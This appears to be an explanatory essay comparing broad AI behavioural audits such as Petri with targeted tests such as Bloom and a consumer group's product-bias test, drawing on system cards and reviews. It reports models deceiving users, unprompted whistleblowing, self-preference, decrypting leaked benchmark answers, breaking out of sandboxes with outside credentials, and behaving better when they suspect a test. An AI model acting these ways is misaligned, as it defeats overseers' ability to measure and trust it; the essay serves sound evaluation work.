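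Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes one example, a tool of the same name for exploring how models misbehave. A researcher starts by writing a "seed", a few sentences of instructions in plain language. One seed describes a hospital patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning him through his drip. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation by writing the tested model's instructions, playing the patient and making up any tool results. If the tested model refuses something, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

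For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, to limit the effect of any one model's bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

Some models also tried to report wrongdoing at the imaginary companies they worked for, without being told to. The researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four possible causes and varied each one. Models were more likely to blow the whistle when they worked autonomously, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Dramatic remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect on only two of the models. Some models even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although their documents described this as harmless. They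 may have been reacting more to the structure of the story than to any real harm.

Petri had shown that the behaviour existed, but the researchers needed a targeted follow-up with controlled variations to find out what triggered it. This is why Petri's makers pair exploration with measurement. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to find out how common it is. Petri 3.0 combines the two tools, with Bloom writing the scenarios and Petri running and judging them. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates this version to May 2026. The current version also has over 170 ready-made seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

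### One concern inside a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, mental health, elections and many other topics. On political bias, its summary describes the model as "slightly more even-handed" than Opus 5. The summary also describes the model's results on safeguards as broadly comparable to Opus 5's, but in longer conversations Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better and surveillance and influence operations worse. Someone who fears stalkers should care about the surveillance result even if the overall results are comparable.

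Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour itself, is closer to the association's concern. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers it in about one page, in a chapter of case studies and targeted evaluations. For its later card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether models scored a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that card, reports a difference of under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and clearer favouritism in Haiku 4.5. The same card includes a broad audit in which "self-serving bias" is one score among many. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes that score as a new low.

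The broad score shows a trend, while the separate test also shows the size of the effect, which is more useful to anyone using Claude to grade other models' work. Neither can show whether a shopping assistant favours the retailer's kettles, because grading transcripts is a different task and the retailer adds its own instructions. The relevant result can also be hard to find. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* openly skips parts of it.

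### The same ranking from two tests

Self-preference is also a rare case in which a developer's published result can be compared directly with a test built separately for one behaviour. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared four Claude models and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased towards itself. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts modelled on the card's test and used it to generate three sets of 50 scenarios for each model. In a typical scenario, the model had to choose the best of several research abstracts, one of which it had supposedly written.

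Bloom ranked the four models in the same order as the card, but the rates differed because the card reported how much more often a model chose an option when the option carried the model's name, while Bloom counted how often the model favoured itself at all. Suppose a model picks a certain abstract 50% of the time without a name and 60% of the time under its own name. The card's method records the increase, while a simple count records 60%. A requester therefore can't apply a threshold from one test to the other.

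Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the matching order is unlikely to be luck. But Anthropic was involved in both tests, and the examples came from the first test, so the agreement is better evidence that Bloom can reproduce a result than that the result is right.

When Bloom's settings changed, Sonnet 4.5 nearly always remained the least biased, but the other three models changed rank. Gupta and colleagues measured how stable the ranking was with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every version of a test gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned.

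### Coverage, cost and ageing

The second version of Petri and Bloom's published tests show how the two approaches spend their effort.

| | Petri, used broadly | Bloom, used on one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 181 scenarios about many behaviours | One behaviour |
| Depth | Two transcripts per scenario for each model | 300 transcripts about the behaviour for each model |
| Researcher's time | Often minutes to explore an idea | A few days for four complete tests |
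| Comparing systems | Better or worse than another model | A rate for each model, under the same settings |
| Ageing | Needs new scenarios as models and risks change | Can write new scenarios from the same description |
| Resistance to gaming | Public seeds, but improvised conversations | Can use scenarios that no model has seen |

Exploratory testing is quick to set up because nobody has to settle a precise definition first. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment about how models reason, and later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The effort comes afterwards, when people have to read the transcripts and work out which problems are real.

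A broad evaluation can compare many models on the same scenarios, but its scores have no natural scale. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Adding more scenarios about deception could raise every model's deception score without any model changing. Results are also harder to interpret when models struggle with the test itself. In the first Petri study, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 often failed to use the simulated tools correctly. Targeted tests from different requesters can be even harder to compare, because each may have its own definition, scenarios and judge.

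Both kinds of test go out of date. Less than four months after Petri's release, Anthropic added 70 seeds and rewrote many of the old ones. The next app update can make a targeted result outdated, although repeating a narrow test is easier than rebuilding a broad one.

Tests with fixed answers can also be compromised when the answers leak. One example is BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model can come across them during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A flattery test has no answer key to leak, but later models can still learn from published transcripts what such a test looks like.

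### The argument for testing on request

The argument for letting outsiders commission their own tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Broad evaluations leave gaps.
2. The people affected by a system know where some of those gaps are.
3. A fresh test is harder to train against than a published one.
4. Tests on request therefore find failures that broad evaluations miss.

Broad evaluations leave gaps because a general set of scenarios can't include every company's instructions, catalogue and customers. Dish, the add-on that tests a model inside its real software, would fill some of these gaps if it worked with shopping apps, but Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes it as a tool for three coding agents.

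A developer can keep filling gaps in its broad evaluations, but only for problems it has heard about, which is a reason to welcome requests for targeted tests. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios and says the company has broadened its testing to include some modelled on real incidents.

It is less certain that affected people know where the gaps are. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and that Petri worked best with concrete instructions from a person. This shows that a person has to supply the ideas, but that person could be a researcher rather than someone affected. The student from Pakistan who compared images of Pakistani and Indian people offers better evidence, because her background helped her know where to look.

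The main objection to commissioned tests is that people ask about problems they have already heard of. After a widely shared story about a chatbot flattering its users, ten charities might commission tests for flattery and none might commission one for a less publicised problem. Requests would probably miss behaviour like the whistleblowing that Petri brought out, because it happened inside simulated companies, where there were no customers to complain about it. Commissioned tests are a good way to follow up problems that people have started to notice, but someone still has to look for the problems they haven't noticed.

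A new test prevents a developer from training on the exact questions beforehand. This protection ends once someone publishes the scenarios, so the association keeps most of its pairs private. A developer can also train the assistant to avoid the behaviour in general. If this makes the assistant fair to all kettles, the association gets what it wanted, but there is a risk that the assistant learns to be fair only when a question looks like a test.

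The premises make the conclusion plausible, and at least one case fits it. Finke and Casper found that Anthropic's models discussed Anthropic's scandals more favourably than other companies' scandals. A test of whether Claude gives higher marks to Claude's transcripts couldn't have revealed this, even though both behaviours concern loyalty. But one example can't show how often targeted tests find failures that broad evaluations miss. No study seems to have used both approaches on the same system with the same budget and counted the confirmed failures each found.

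### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness affects both broad and targeted tests, and the evidence for it has grown stronger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

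A model can also notice that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. Noticing the test can make the result look too good, if the model behaves better because of it, or too bad, if the model plays along with an obviously fictional crime.

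*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 and the previous version were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Some runs included a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also didn't measure how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without being told.

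Good results need careful interpretation. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area for running software, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could reflect a real improvement, a better ability to recognize tests, or both.

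Even measuring models' awareness of being tested is difficult. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic's own tests and Petri gave conflicting results on whether that model's awareness had increased. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

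More realistic tests help up to a point. In Petri 2.0, rewriting the seeds and filtering out implausible messages cut Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the rewriting also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that a model didn't notice the opportunity. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code. This raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the tested models cheated. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, making individual messages more natural did not make long flattery tests more realistic.

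The association's test is partly protected from being recognized as a test. The evaluator asks an ordinary question, which of two kettles to buy, in the real app. Each conversation includes only one arrangement of the brand names, so the assistant can't see the swap. The wording still needs care, since Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people did. The association should base its messages on ones that members have sent.

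### False alarms across many requests

Making it easier to request tests also makes false alarms more common, even if every test is done perfectly. Suppose 20 groups each test a harmless system, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group announces a problem that doesn't exist is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, the same as for one evaluator who checks 20 subgroups.

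Broad evaluations have the same problem with false alarms. With 36 independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%, though Petri's figure would be lower because its 36 scores overlap. But a reader of a broad report can see that there were 36 scores. When 20 groups work separately and 19 of them don't publish their unremarkable results, the public sees one alarming test and doesn't know about the others.

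The reliability of an alarm also depends on how often the requesters' suspicions are correct. Suppose 100 groups commission tests that each have an 80% chance of detecting a real problem and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. If 10 of the suspicions are correct, the tests will on average produce 8 true alarms and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms will be false. If 50 are correct, they will on average produce 40 true alarms and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% will be false. Collecting user reports before commissioning a test can therefore make an alarm more believable.

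The groups could all use a stricter standard. Dividing 5% by 20 gives each test a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 tests just under 5%. The association would then need about 240 pairs instead of 125 to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true skew of 12 points.

It is usually cheaper to repeat only the tests that raise an alarm, using new scenarios. A harmless system is then wrongly flagged only if it raises a false alarm twice, which again happens 0.25% of the time. On average, the 20 groups would have to repeat one test. This approach would miss some real problems, because two tests that each detect a fault 80% of the time both detect it only 64% of the time. The second test should therefore be larger than the first. If a public register listed every commissioned test before it started, and its result afterwards, readers could see how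 many tests raised no alarm for each one that did.

### Using both kinds of test

Suppose complaints to the association mention kitchen appliances and pushy sales talk. An evaluator could spend the first week exploring with a dozen Petri seeds based on the complaints. If Petri can't connect to the retailer's app, staff could talk to the assistant themselves. The evaluator might find that pushy sales talk is rare, but that the assistant often recommends the house brand to people who say they are in a hurry.

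The association uses the targeted test to investigate this discovery, but doesn't count the discovery itself in the test's results. It writes a definition, adds hurried shoppers to its flip test and runs new pairs. If the results suggest a problem, the association checks them with a second set of pairs.

The developer can then add a confirmed problem to its broad evaluation, so that every later version is tested for it. Developers already include questions this narrow. The review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a section of the newest Claude card on whether the model publishes harmful content on sites where programmers share software packages. The association could give the retailer half of its pairs for this purpose and keep the other half private, to check that the next version hasn't simply learned the shared pairs.
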